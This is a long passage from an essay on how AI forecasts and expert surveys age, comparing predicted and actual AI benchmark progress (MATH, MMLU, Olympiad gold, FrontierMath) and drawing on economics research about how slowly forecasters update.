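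Researchers have also revised some forecasts to later dates. Of the 18 tasks that Sandkühler and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds, as did the occupations of surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson. Some of this is expected, since any forecast should move later when its early years pass without the event. Because dates have moved in both directions, readers can't correct these surveys by shifting every date by the same amount.

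### Answers about extinction

Respondents also estimated how likely high-level machine intelligence is to have good or bad long-run effects on humanity. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Researchers thus came to expect the technology thirteen years sooner without becoming more worried about its outcome. On a separate question about the chance that AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 5% both times and the mean was about 16%. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a moderate change could easily have gone unnoticed.

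These answers are compatible with the shorter timelines because neither question had a deadline. Someone who now expects a danger to arrive in 2047 instead of 2060 has no reason to change their estimate of the chance that it ever happens. Their estimate of the chance that it happens by 2050 should rise, and a government planning for the next few decades needs that second estimate. In 2023 the organisers added a version with a time limit, but the limit was 100 years, and there was no earlier answer to compare it with.

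### Two years from the answers to the journal

The 2023 round closed on 24 October. Sandkühler and colleagues posted a preprint in January 2024, and the journal version appeared in October 2025. Anyone who waited for the journal version got answers that were two years old, although the last two rounds were much less than two years apart. AI Impacts calls journal publication "costly and slow" and notes that the preprint made the results available more than a year sooner.

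AI had advanced in other ways by then. Sandkühler and colleagues cite the April 2024 AI Index, an annual report on AI progress, which put AI behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The public waited longer for even a first release of the 2024 results. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked an online forum for something newer than the existing surveys (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon", and at the end of October she was still saying they were coming soon. AI Impacts had surveyed researchers in three consecutive years, but at least ten months after the third survey, the public had results from only two. AI Impacts should probably speed up its analysis next, since another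 round would only add to the unpublished results.

Meanwhile, the 2047 date has stayed in use. In August 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* gave it as the most recent result in the series. In April 2026, 30 months after the researchers had answered, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* listed it among the key findings of expert surveys on when general AI will arrive. Both works give the year of the survey, so an attentive reader can see how old the forecast is but can't tell what the same researchers would say now.

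Newer surveys of other questions don't fill the gap. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In October 2023, 35% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two figures don't show that support for a slowdown rose, because a person can feel more hopeful about slower progress and still oppose a policy to bring it about.

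## Were past AI forecasts wrong because they were old, or wrong from the start?

Another survey round helps most when the earlier forecasts have gone out of date, so its value depends on how much of the error in past AI forecasts came from age. Organisers have now scored several AI forecasting contests from 2021 to 2025, and the forecasts are dated, so we can roughly estimate that share.

### Splitting an error into three parts

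In the earlier example, a forecaster says 20% when the evidence justifies 35%, and a year later a well-informed person would say 70%. Now suppose the event happens. The forecast was 80 points too low, and the gap splits like this:

1 − 0.20 = (0.35 − 0.20) + (0.70 − 0.35) + (1 − 0.70) = 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.30

The original error is still 15 points, and ageing still adds 35. The remaining 30 points are surprise, because even a well-informed person making a fresh forecast would have missed by that much.

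Averaged over many questions, squared errors split in the same way. If q is the forecast that the evidence justified on the day, and the later forecast pt is well calibrated, then

E[(p0 − Y)²] = (q − p0)² + E[(pt − q)²] + E[pt(1 − pt)].

The squares don't add up like this for a single event, so the estimates below are in percentage points.

The split is rough in practice because nobody can observe q, which has to be estimated from other forecasts made at about the same time. The border between ageing and surprise also depends on when the last round takes place, because forecasters in a round held a week before the event can use news that wasn't available in a round held a year earlier.

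### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. The two best known were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years, for a prize pool of $5,000 per question.

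When the best MATH score was 6.9%, the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video test, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attacks.

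Google published the MATH score, which came from its Minerva model, on 30 June, the day the question resolved. Another round of forecasts in the last week of June would hardly have helped. Most of the error therefore seems to have arisen because the result surprised forecasters, not because their forecasts were old.

One commenter on Steinhardt's post disagreed, at least in part. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Few models had been tested on MATH by the summer of 2021, so the commenter thought forecasters should have given a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. Hypermind also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities.

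But forecasters without that limit also expected slower progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. It seems that a jump to 50% was hard to expect, but that the narrow ranges around 12.7% were a mistake when they were made.

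Minerva also made the contest's remaining MATH forecasts out of date, because the forecasters had not expected a score of just over 50% until June 2025. On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own new forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were slightly better. Two questions aren't many, but one new round of forecasts within three weeks of the Minerva news was enough to put the next year's results well inside the expected range.

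Hypermind's forecasters had another four weeks and did worse on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July. Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give about 74.2%. The actual result, from GPT-4, was far outside the forecasters' range. Nobody could have known how good GPT-4 would be, but setting the median below what existing methods could probably achieve was an avoidable error.

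### A tournament that stopped in October 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. They made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four were about AI performance, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

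| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts could read the same papers and each other's arguments. The superforecasters were on average 90 points short of the outcome, and adopting the experts' numbers would have closed 15 of those points when they made their forecasts. Probably at least a sixth of the gap was therefore there from the start, since the experts may have been too cautious as well.

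The four questions about AI progress are only weak evidence that experts forecast AI better. A good year for language models raises the scores on all four, so they are close to being one question. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

### What the superforecasters could have known about MATH

The tournament collected forecasts for 2024 in several stages, and forecasters typically gave their first-stage answers in July 2022. At that stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had already scored 50.3% on 30 June. Anyone who knew this and still gave 55% saw only a 5% chance that the score would rise by more than about five points in two years, even though it had risen by more than forty points in the previous year.

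More likely, the forecasters didn't know about Minerva. Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva before the deadline. Either way, the information was public, so this part of the error was avoidable.

Forecasters corrected some of this in the later stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", and the superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably. Asking again helped here because people had missed information that was already available, which the three-part split would count as an error on the day. A second round gives people another chance to look things up, even if nothing has happened in the meantime.

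By October the experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own forecast of 80.7%. The superforecasters were still lower.

The forecasts then became outdated. In August 2023, Steinhardt compared them with the live Metaculus forecasts for the same benchmarks. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. Those chances were five and ten times the 5% implied by a 95th percentile. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU.

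These ratios overstate the effect of age. Metaculus users already expected fast progress in the summer of 2022, so some of the difference would have existed then. Age probably affected the MMLU forecasts most, because GPT-4 set the record on that benchmark in the intervening months.

### Climate technology and two simple rules

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate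 on climate technology.

No dated forecasts from 2023 or early 2024 are available to show whether another round would have lowered these numbers, but a comparison with simple rules gives some indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tested one rule that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Both used only information from 2022, and individual forecasters did not beat either over the 38 questions. Some of the forecasters' error was therefore probably avoidable from the start.

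The questions were also easy for the rules, because many involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. If twenty independent events each have a 3% chance, the probability that none occurs is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so a rule that says "never" has a better than even chance of a perfect score. That rule would have been useless for the Olympiad, where the interesting possibility was something that had never happened before.

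Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more dependably. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend. Pooling cancels out individual mistakes made on the same day, so it doesn't require a later round.

The tournament is better known for its forecasts of human extinction, which date from the same October. The superforecasters' median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the experts' better results on the four AI measures alone are not a reason to prefer their higher number.

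### Olympiad gold, from 2021 to July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual six-problem contest for school students. A gold medal usually takes five full solutions, though in some years four are enough. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five, just enough for gold that year.

The superforecasters' 2.3% now looks badly wrong, but most other public forecasts from that period were low too. In November 2021 Metaculus users put the chance of IMO gold by 2025 at about 8%, and their median date was 2039. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI. Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

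Christiano had started at 4%, but he doubled his forecast within days, after spending a few hours looking through past problems and medal thresholds. AI had not improved in that time, so the four added points corrected an error that was there from the start. He later described it as "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". But he also said that public progress in AI mathematics over the next four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so he attributed most of his miss to unexpectedly fast progress.

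In the summer of 2022, a commenter on Steinhardt's results was surprised that Metaculus users had hardly moved their Olympiad date after Minerva. They later moved it a long way. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) showed July 2026 when it had 281 forecasters, with a quarter of the probability on dates before March 2025. Once 296 people had forecast, the median was 15 August 2026.

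That question can't show how early the crowd foresaw the gold-medal results of July 2025, because it counts only open-source systems. The models from Google and OpenAI didn't qualify, so a median of August 2026 could have been reasonable even after they won gold. At least one observer suspected in 2021 that most forecasters hadn't noticed the open-source condition, which makes the early median of 2039 hard to interpret too.

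Manifold had a market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, without the open-source condition. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* opened in early 2022, and its price gives a better picture of the live forecast:

| Date | Forecaster | Chance of gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Metaculus users | 8% |
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | at least 16% |
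| Early 2022 | Manifold | 58%, then 40% |
| October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% |
| October 2022 | Tournament experts | 8.6% |
| July 2024, after news of AlphaProof's silver medal | Manifold | 69% |
| Later, before Christiano clarified the rules | Manifold | 82% |
| Before the July 2025 contest | Manifold | 45% |
| 19 July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement | Manifold | 93% |

A single trader moved the Manifold market from 58% to 40% early on, so its first prices reflect very few opinions, even if they look accurate in hindsight. Excluding those prices, the live forecast was above 50% a year before the medal, then fell back below 50% before the contest.

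Clearer rules may explain part of that fall. When the price was 82%, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* were asking how the bet would be judged. By the time it was 45%, Christiano had explained that the AI must finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, as students do, and would get no partial credit. AlphaProof had taken days over the 2024 problems. A trader could therefore have become less confident about the bet without changing their mind about AI's mathematical ability.

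Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published shortly before the contest, ignored the time limit and gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, provided Google released its results.

These numbers allow a rough split of the superforecasters' 98-point miss. If 16% was justified in 2022, about 14 points were avoidable when they made the forecast. A well-informed forecast just before the contest was between 45% and 70%, so repeating the survey then would have removed another 29 to 54 points. The remaining 30 to 55 points were a surprise even to well-informed forecasters. A round in August 2024, soon after AlphaProof's silver medal, would have provided most of the improvement that later rounds could.

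Much of the surprise when language models won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) came from luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI had given only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, usually the hardest two, or find a creative solution. Days later, two models solved problem 3. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. The same models would have missed gold on a harder set of problems.

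An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said the result surprised many of the company's own researchers. Outsiders could hardly have predicted it, even if surveyed more often. By the 2026 Olympiad, the choice of problems no longer mattered much. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got full marks that year.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey covered a shorter horizon. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked about the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* counts 421 respondents, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

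| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
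| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it mixed answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. The median answer was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

This comes closest to testing what one extra survey round would do. A survey that closed in early December would have missed by 30 points, and one that opened in January would have missed by 10 in the other direction. The second group contains different people, so the change doesn't show individuals revising their forecasts, but o3 is by far the most plausible cause.

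Some of the overshoot came from the starting figure. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% in its own tests, but Epoch AI later measured 18.7% at best, and the question was resolved using Epoch AI's numbers. People who extrapolated from 25% had good reason to raise their forecasts, but they started too high.

The Cybench forecasts were wrong for different reasons, which had little to do with their age. Some respondents ignored the trend in earlier scores. Many also misjudged companies' incentives, expecting them to hide high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. They doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help, as did experts in a biosecurity study whose forecasts became outdated within months.

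For revenue, the gap can be split with a little arithmetic. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4. Applying this to the correct starting figure gives

3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $21.8 billion.

The old starting figure therefore explains up to $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion miss, or about 40%. With Epoch AI's assumption of threefold growth, the corrected forecast is only $19.2 billion and the share falls to 22%. The rest of the miss comes from growth by a factor of about 4.8, faster than even these optimistic respondents expected. The better starting figure may not have been public when people answered, so they may not have been able to avoid the first part of the miss. A survey round in spring 2025 could have used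 that figure.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the answer, but the average across the seven questions was about 77%. This suggests that these forecasters usually had a reasonable sense of how much could change in a year.

This doesn't show that one-year forecasts are reliable in general. Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Superforecasters in 2022 expected much slower progress. The shorter horizon presumably helped, but so did asking people who already expected rapid progress.

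### One forecaster's account of his own errors

In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its effects, made formal forecasts for an expert panel, including that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

He gives two main reasons why his earlier forecasts were too low. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell without more data whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. Second, he treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, although on the trend he was using, a rise from 2% to 4% represented as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He could have corrected this second error in August 2025 without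 any new information. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both, and his forecasts improved.

Todd's forecast for unsolved mathematics was further off. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027, and the median date in the 2024 AI Impacts survey was about 2054. In September 2026 an AI system seems to have solved one, though formal validation could take several years. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025, but with thousands of public forecasts, somebody will usually be right by chance.

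Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. He could have learned from a monthly survey how fast FrontierMath scores were rising, but the scores wouldn't have affected his forecast much until he changed that assumption.

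## Do forecasters who are asked again change their answers enough?

Repeating a survey corrects outdated forecasts only if respondents take enough account of what has happened since they last answered. The best evidence on whether they do comes from economics, where professional forecasters have answered the same questions about inflation and growth every quarter for decades, and most of their forecasts can be checked against outcomes within about a year.

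### Measuring how far an average lags behind the news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko measure the lag using only a group's average forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose that in each period a random share λ of the forecasters learns nothing new and keeps the old forecast, while the rest update fully. Let Ft be the average forecast in period t, and let Et be the forecast that uses all the information available at that time. Then

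Ft = (1 − λ)Et + λFt−1.

Solving this for Et and subtracting Ft gives

Et − Ft = λ/(1 − λ) × (Ft − Ft−1).

The outcome x differs from Et only because of later news, which nobody could have predicted at time t. The error of the average forecast is therefore

x − Ft = λ/(1 − λ) × (Ft − Ft−1) + later news.

If everyone is up to date, λ is zero and the latest revision does not help predict the forecast error. But if some people have yet to update, a rise in the average forecast predicts that the outcome will be higher than the new average.

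For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimate the multiplier λ/(1 − λ) at 1.23, which makes λ 1.23/2.23, or about 0.55. The survey is quarterly, so forecasters go an average of 1/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.2 quarters between updates, which is the six to seven months mentioned earlier. If the average inflation forecast rises from 2% to 2.4%, inflation should exceed the new forecast by 1.23 × 0.4 ≈ 0.5 points on average, coming out at about 2.9%. The forecasters would then have made less than half of the change that the news justified.

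The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.50 and a plausible range of roughly four to ten months. When Coibion and Gorodnichenko pool inflation with four other economic variables, the average time between updates falls to four months, and with thirteen variables it is about five.

Anyone who has the last two average forecasts can use the equation to correct the latest one, but the gain may be small. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by the economist Christopher Crowe in which this correction reduced the mean squared error of average forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

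The measured lag also depends on how often forecasters are surveyed. Sheng and Wallen, in *Information Rigidity in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used monthly forecasts of growth and inflation from seven large economies between 1990 and 2012. They counted how many forecasters made a revision large enough to matter, and found a lag of two to three months. When they kept only every sixth month of the same data, the measured lag was about five months longer. A forecaster who updates every two months looks slow in a half-yearly survey, because the survey can't record an update until the next round. An annual survey of AI researchers would exaggerate their inattention even more.

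### A version that needs no outcomes

Many AI questions won't resolve for decades, so nobody can calculate the error on the left-hand side of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's equation. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, avoid this problem by comparing each revision with the one before it. Subtracting last period's version of the first equation from this period's gives

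Ft − Ft−1 = λ(Ft−1 − Ft−2) + (1 − λ)(Et − Et−1).

The last term is a revision to a fully informed forecast, so it should be unpredictable. Any tendency of the average forecast to keep moving in the same direction must then come from λ. Dovern and colleagues estimate λ using three-month revisions to growth forecasts for 36 countries. Their estimate is about 0.4 when the end of the forecast year is close, and somewhat higher around the turn of the year.

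An organiser could apply this to a panel on AI risk. If λ were 0.4 and the panel's average probability rose by five points in one quarter, it should rise by another two points in the next, even if nothing else happened. But a usable estimate needs dozens of pairs of consecutive revisions, and three rounds give only one pair. The AI Impacts survey has had only four rounds. In addition, the derivation applies to means, not medians.

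### Faster updating after visible events

The lag is shorter when the news is hard to ignore. Coibion and Gorodnichenko find that forecasters are still slow to update in the first quarters of a US recession. One to two years after the recession starts, the lag is too small to distinguish from zero, and it stays low for about two years before growing again. Sheng and Wallen also find shorter lags in recessions and when financial markets are volatile.

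Forecasters responded much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their usual lag disappeared for the next three quarters. In August 2001 the average forecaster expected the US economy to grow by about 2% in the year to early 2002. In a special survey that October, the average forecast was −0.5%. By February forecasters had raised it substantially, which suggests that they had overreacted.

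Most economic shocks are less obvious. *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2008) finds that after such a shock, the error in the average forecast takes between six months and a year to halve. People also seem to become less attentive during long calm periods. The lag in US forecasts was shortest in 1983–84, after a turbulent decade, and then grew for more than twenty years as the economy became steadier.

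AI news also varies in how widely it is noticed. Almost everybody in the field heard about ChatGPT within weeks, but many superforecasters seem to have missed the Minerva result on MATH. If AI forecasters behave like economists, a survey round held right after a famous launch should capture most of its effect, while technical results may take several rounds to show up in the average forecast.

### An average can lag when everyone is paying attention

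The same equations also describe a group in which everyone updates every time. Suppose inflation has risen by one point, and each of 40 forecasters gets a different reading of the rise, too high or too low by a point or more. Each forecaster knows that her reading is unreliable, so she is right to move only a fraction G of the way towards it. The errors in the readings mostly cancel when we average the 40 forecasts, so the average rises by only about G of a point. Someone who could see all 40 readings would know that inflation had risen by about one point.

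In this model, 1 − G takes the place of λ, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko's inflation estimate implies a G of about 0.45. The published averages fit both models equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

Most of that evidence favours noisy information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko find that forecasters are later to update on some variables than on others. If the cause were a failure to look at new information, they should be equally late on every variable, because a forecaster who updates would update everything. The persistence of each variable and the noise in its data explain about 20–30% of the variation in this delay across countries and variables. Dovern and colleagues find that individuals revise their growth forecasts quite often, and that the average forecast responds much more slowly than individual forecasts do.

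Forecasters might also revise slowly to protect their reputations, since a consultant who changes her forecast every quarter may lose clients. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that this explains much, partly because academics, whose forecasts are all for publication, show less lag than commercial banks. That comparison is debatable, because banks also have reputations to protect. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's better evidence is that anonymous consumers also lag, as do inflation forecasts derived from market prices.

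The best remedy for a panel depends on why its forecasters change their answers too little. If they haven't looked at the new evidence, a reminder or an extra round should help. If they have looked but each has a different part of the evidence, they need to see one another's information, or the organiser needs to move the average forecast further than the members moved their own.

### Individuals who overreact

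When an average forecast lags, the individual forecasters aren't necessarily underreacting. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test to 22 series of forecasts, first to the averages and then to individuals. The average underreacted in 17 series, though the result was statistically significant in only nine of them. Individuals overreacted in 14 series.

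In forecasts of US GDP growth in current prices, the average forecast moves too little, while individual forecasters change theirs too much. When the average forecast rises by one point, growth turns out 0.56 points above the new average. When a single forecaster raises her forecast by one point, growth turns out 0.22 points below her new figure.

Individual forecasters can overreact while their average underreacts, because each person responds too strongly to her own information and not at all to information that only others have. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should. Suppose each person should move 40% of the way toward her own noisy reading. If everyone overreacts by half, each person moves 60% of the way and so does the average, but the group's combined information justifies a larger move.

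Careless answers could also look like overreaction. If somebody accidentally types a number that is too high, her revision looks large and the outcome falls below her forecast. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions for one date with errors for another, and still found overreaction. But individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates.

*Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* (Fuhrer, 2017) also analyses individual answers, including those from one of the same US surveys, but reaches a different conclusion. Fuhrer finds that professional forecasters revise too gradually, because they stay close to their own last forecast while moving towards the previous round's median. Using the median is sensible, since it contains other people's information, but Fuhrer objects to the weight forecasters still give their own old number after seeing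 newer evidence. The two studies use different tests, and it remains unclear whether the typical individual revises too quickly or too slowly.

Whether forecasters change their answers enough may depend on how large the news is. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, find that forecasters of company sales underreact to typical news and overreact to very large surprises. The title of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) seems to suggest the opposite, but both can be true because a large surprise can be weak evidence. If a company's sales jump by 60% because of one unusual order, the jump is a poor guide to next year's sales, and someone who extrapolates it will overreact.

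Economists have found that average expectations often move too little after a shock and then overshoot. In the model of inflation expectations in *Inflation -- who cares?* (2021), the error changes sign after about five or six periods. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) reports delayed overreaction in forecasts of economic output at horizons from three months to a year. Correcting for constant underreaction would make such forecasts worse once they start to overshoot.

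AI Digest's survey for 2025 provides a small example from AI. Answers about FrontierMath went from too low to too high after OpenAI announced o3. An organiser who saw that rise and assumed the group still had not updated enough would have raised a forecast that was already too high.

### Frequent updaters in a forecasting tournament

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how individuals update their forecasts when they can do so at any time. Their 515 forecasters were volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters worked alone and chose from 481 geopolitical questions, which were open for a median of 81 days. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the organisers calculated a Brier score for every day, on the scale from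 0 to 2.

Most forecasters rarely changed their answers. The average forecaster answered 113 questions and updated on only 43 of them. They made about two different forecasts per question, including the first, and a typical revision was 20 percentage points.

To test whether updating habits were related to accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues repeatedly split the questions in half at random. They measured each person's habits on one half and accuracy on the other, so luck on a few questions couldn't create the link. A typical forecaster without training had a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). A forecaster who updated more often by one standard deviation, making 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7, had an expected score of 0.33. A forecaster whose revisions were 10 points instead of 20 also had an expected score of 0.33.

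Forecasters could also re-enter their old answer, which shows that they had returned to the question and decided not to change their answer. Forecasters who did this more often had slightly worse scores. A forecaster who re-entered her old answer in 37% of her forecasts, instead of the usual 19%, had an expected score of 0.37.

Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last ones were clearly better. Part of that advantage comes from timing, because the last forecast of someone who answers only once, on the first day, is nearly three months old when the question closes. Frequent updaters were still more accurate after Atanasov and colleagues adjusted for when people made each forecast. People who made small revisions, by contrast, had better forecasts from the start and so had less to correct.

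Dividing the forecasters at the median for each habit gives four groups:

| Updating habit | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent revisions | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

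Stale forecasts lose accuracy in discrimination, which corresponds to the refinement part of the Brier score. Discrimination accounts for most of the difference between the best and worst groups.

### Would larger revisions have helped?

Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. For example, if a forecaster went from 25% to 45% and then down to 9%, making her revisions 30% larger would take her from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. They then scored the last forecast on each question.

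Revisions 20–30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%, while revisions 30% smaller would have worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones, so forecasters generally underreacted slightly. Choosing better forecasters would have improved the average score far more. The half who made smaller revisions averaged 0.22 on their last forecasts, against 0.29 for the other half.

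The best forecasters made small changes because their earlier answers were good, so telling people to make smaller changes would be a mistake. Someone who starts at 10% when the evidence justifies 60% needs a large revision, and making it in small steps would keep her wrong for longer.

Atanasov and colleagues also applied Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, which gave an apparently opposite result. Forecasts moved too much on average, and only the people who made small revisions moved by about the right amount. Both results can be correct, because people can move too little overall while also making unnecessary moves along the way. If a forecast goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30%, the movement test counts both changes. In the simulation they cancel, because making each change 30% larger still returns the forecast to its starting point.

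### Why asking more often may not produce the same gains

Forecasters chose how often to update, and their choice was a very stable habit. A person's updating frequency on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with their frequency on the other half, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. Frequent updaters also logged in more often, opened more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Any of these differences could explain part of their accuracy.

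A monthly email from a survey organiser would make people answer more often without giving them those other qualities. A busy expert's response would count as an answer whether she had read the news and reconsidered her forecast or just re-entered last month's number.

The training experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect because Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to receive about an hour of training or none. Training made forecasters roughly 8–10% more accurate. Trained forecasters made 12% smaller revisions and updated about 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that more frequent updating accounts for 17% of the gain in accuracy, with a range from slightly below zero to 35%. But training also taught people to look up how often similar events had happened before and to combine several sources,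 which could improve forecasts regardless of how often people updated them.

Each additional update may also improve accuracy less than the one before. Superforecasters in the same tournament averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, and the link between update frequency and accuracy was weaker among them and not statistically significant. Going from one forecast to two in three months probably helps more than going from five to six.

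A direct test would randomly assign some people to answer every month and others every six months, then compare their forecasts on the same dates. It would also need to record whether people looked for new information before answering. Otherwise, if the monthly group did no better, it would be unclear whether new information had failed to help or people had never looked for it.

### From three-month geopolitical questions to AI

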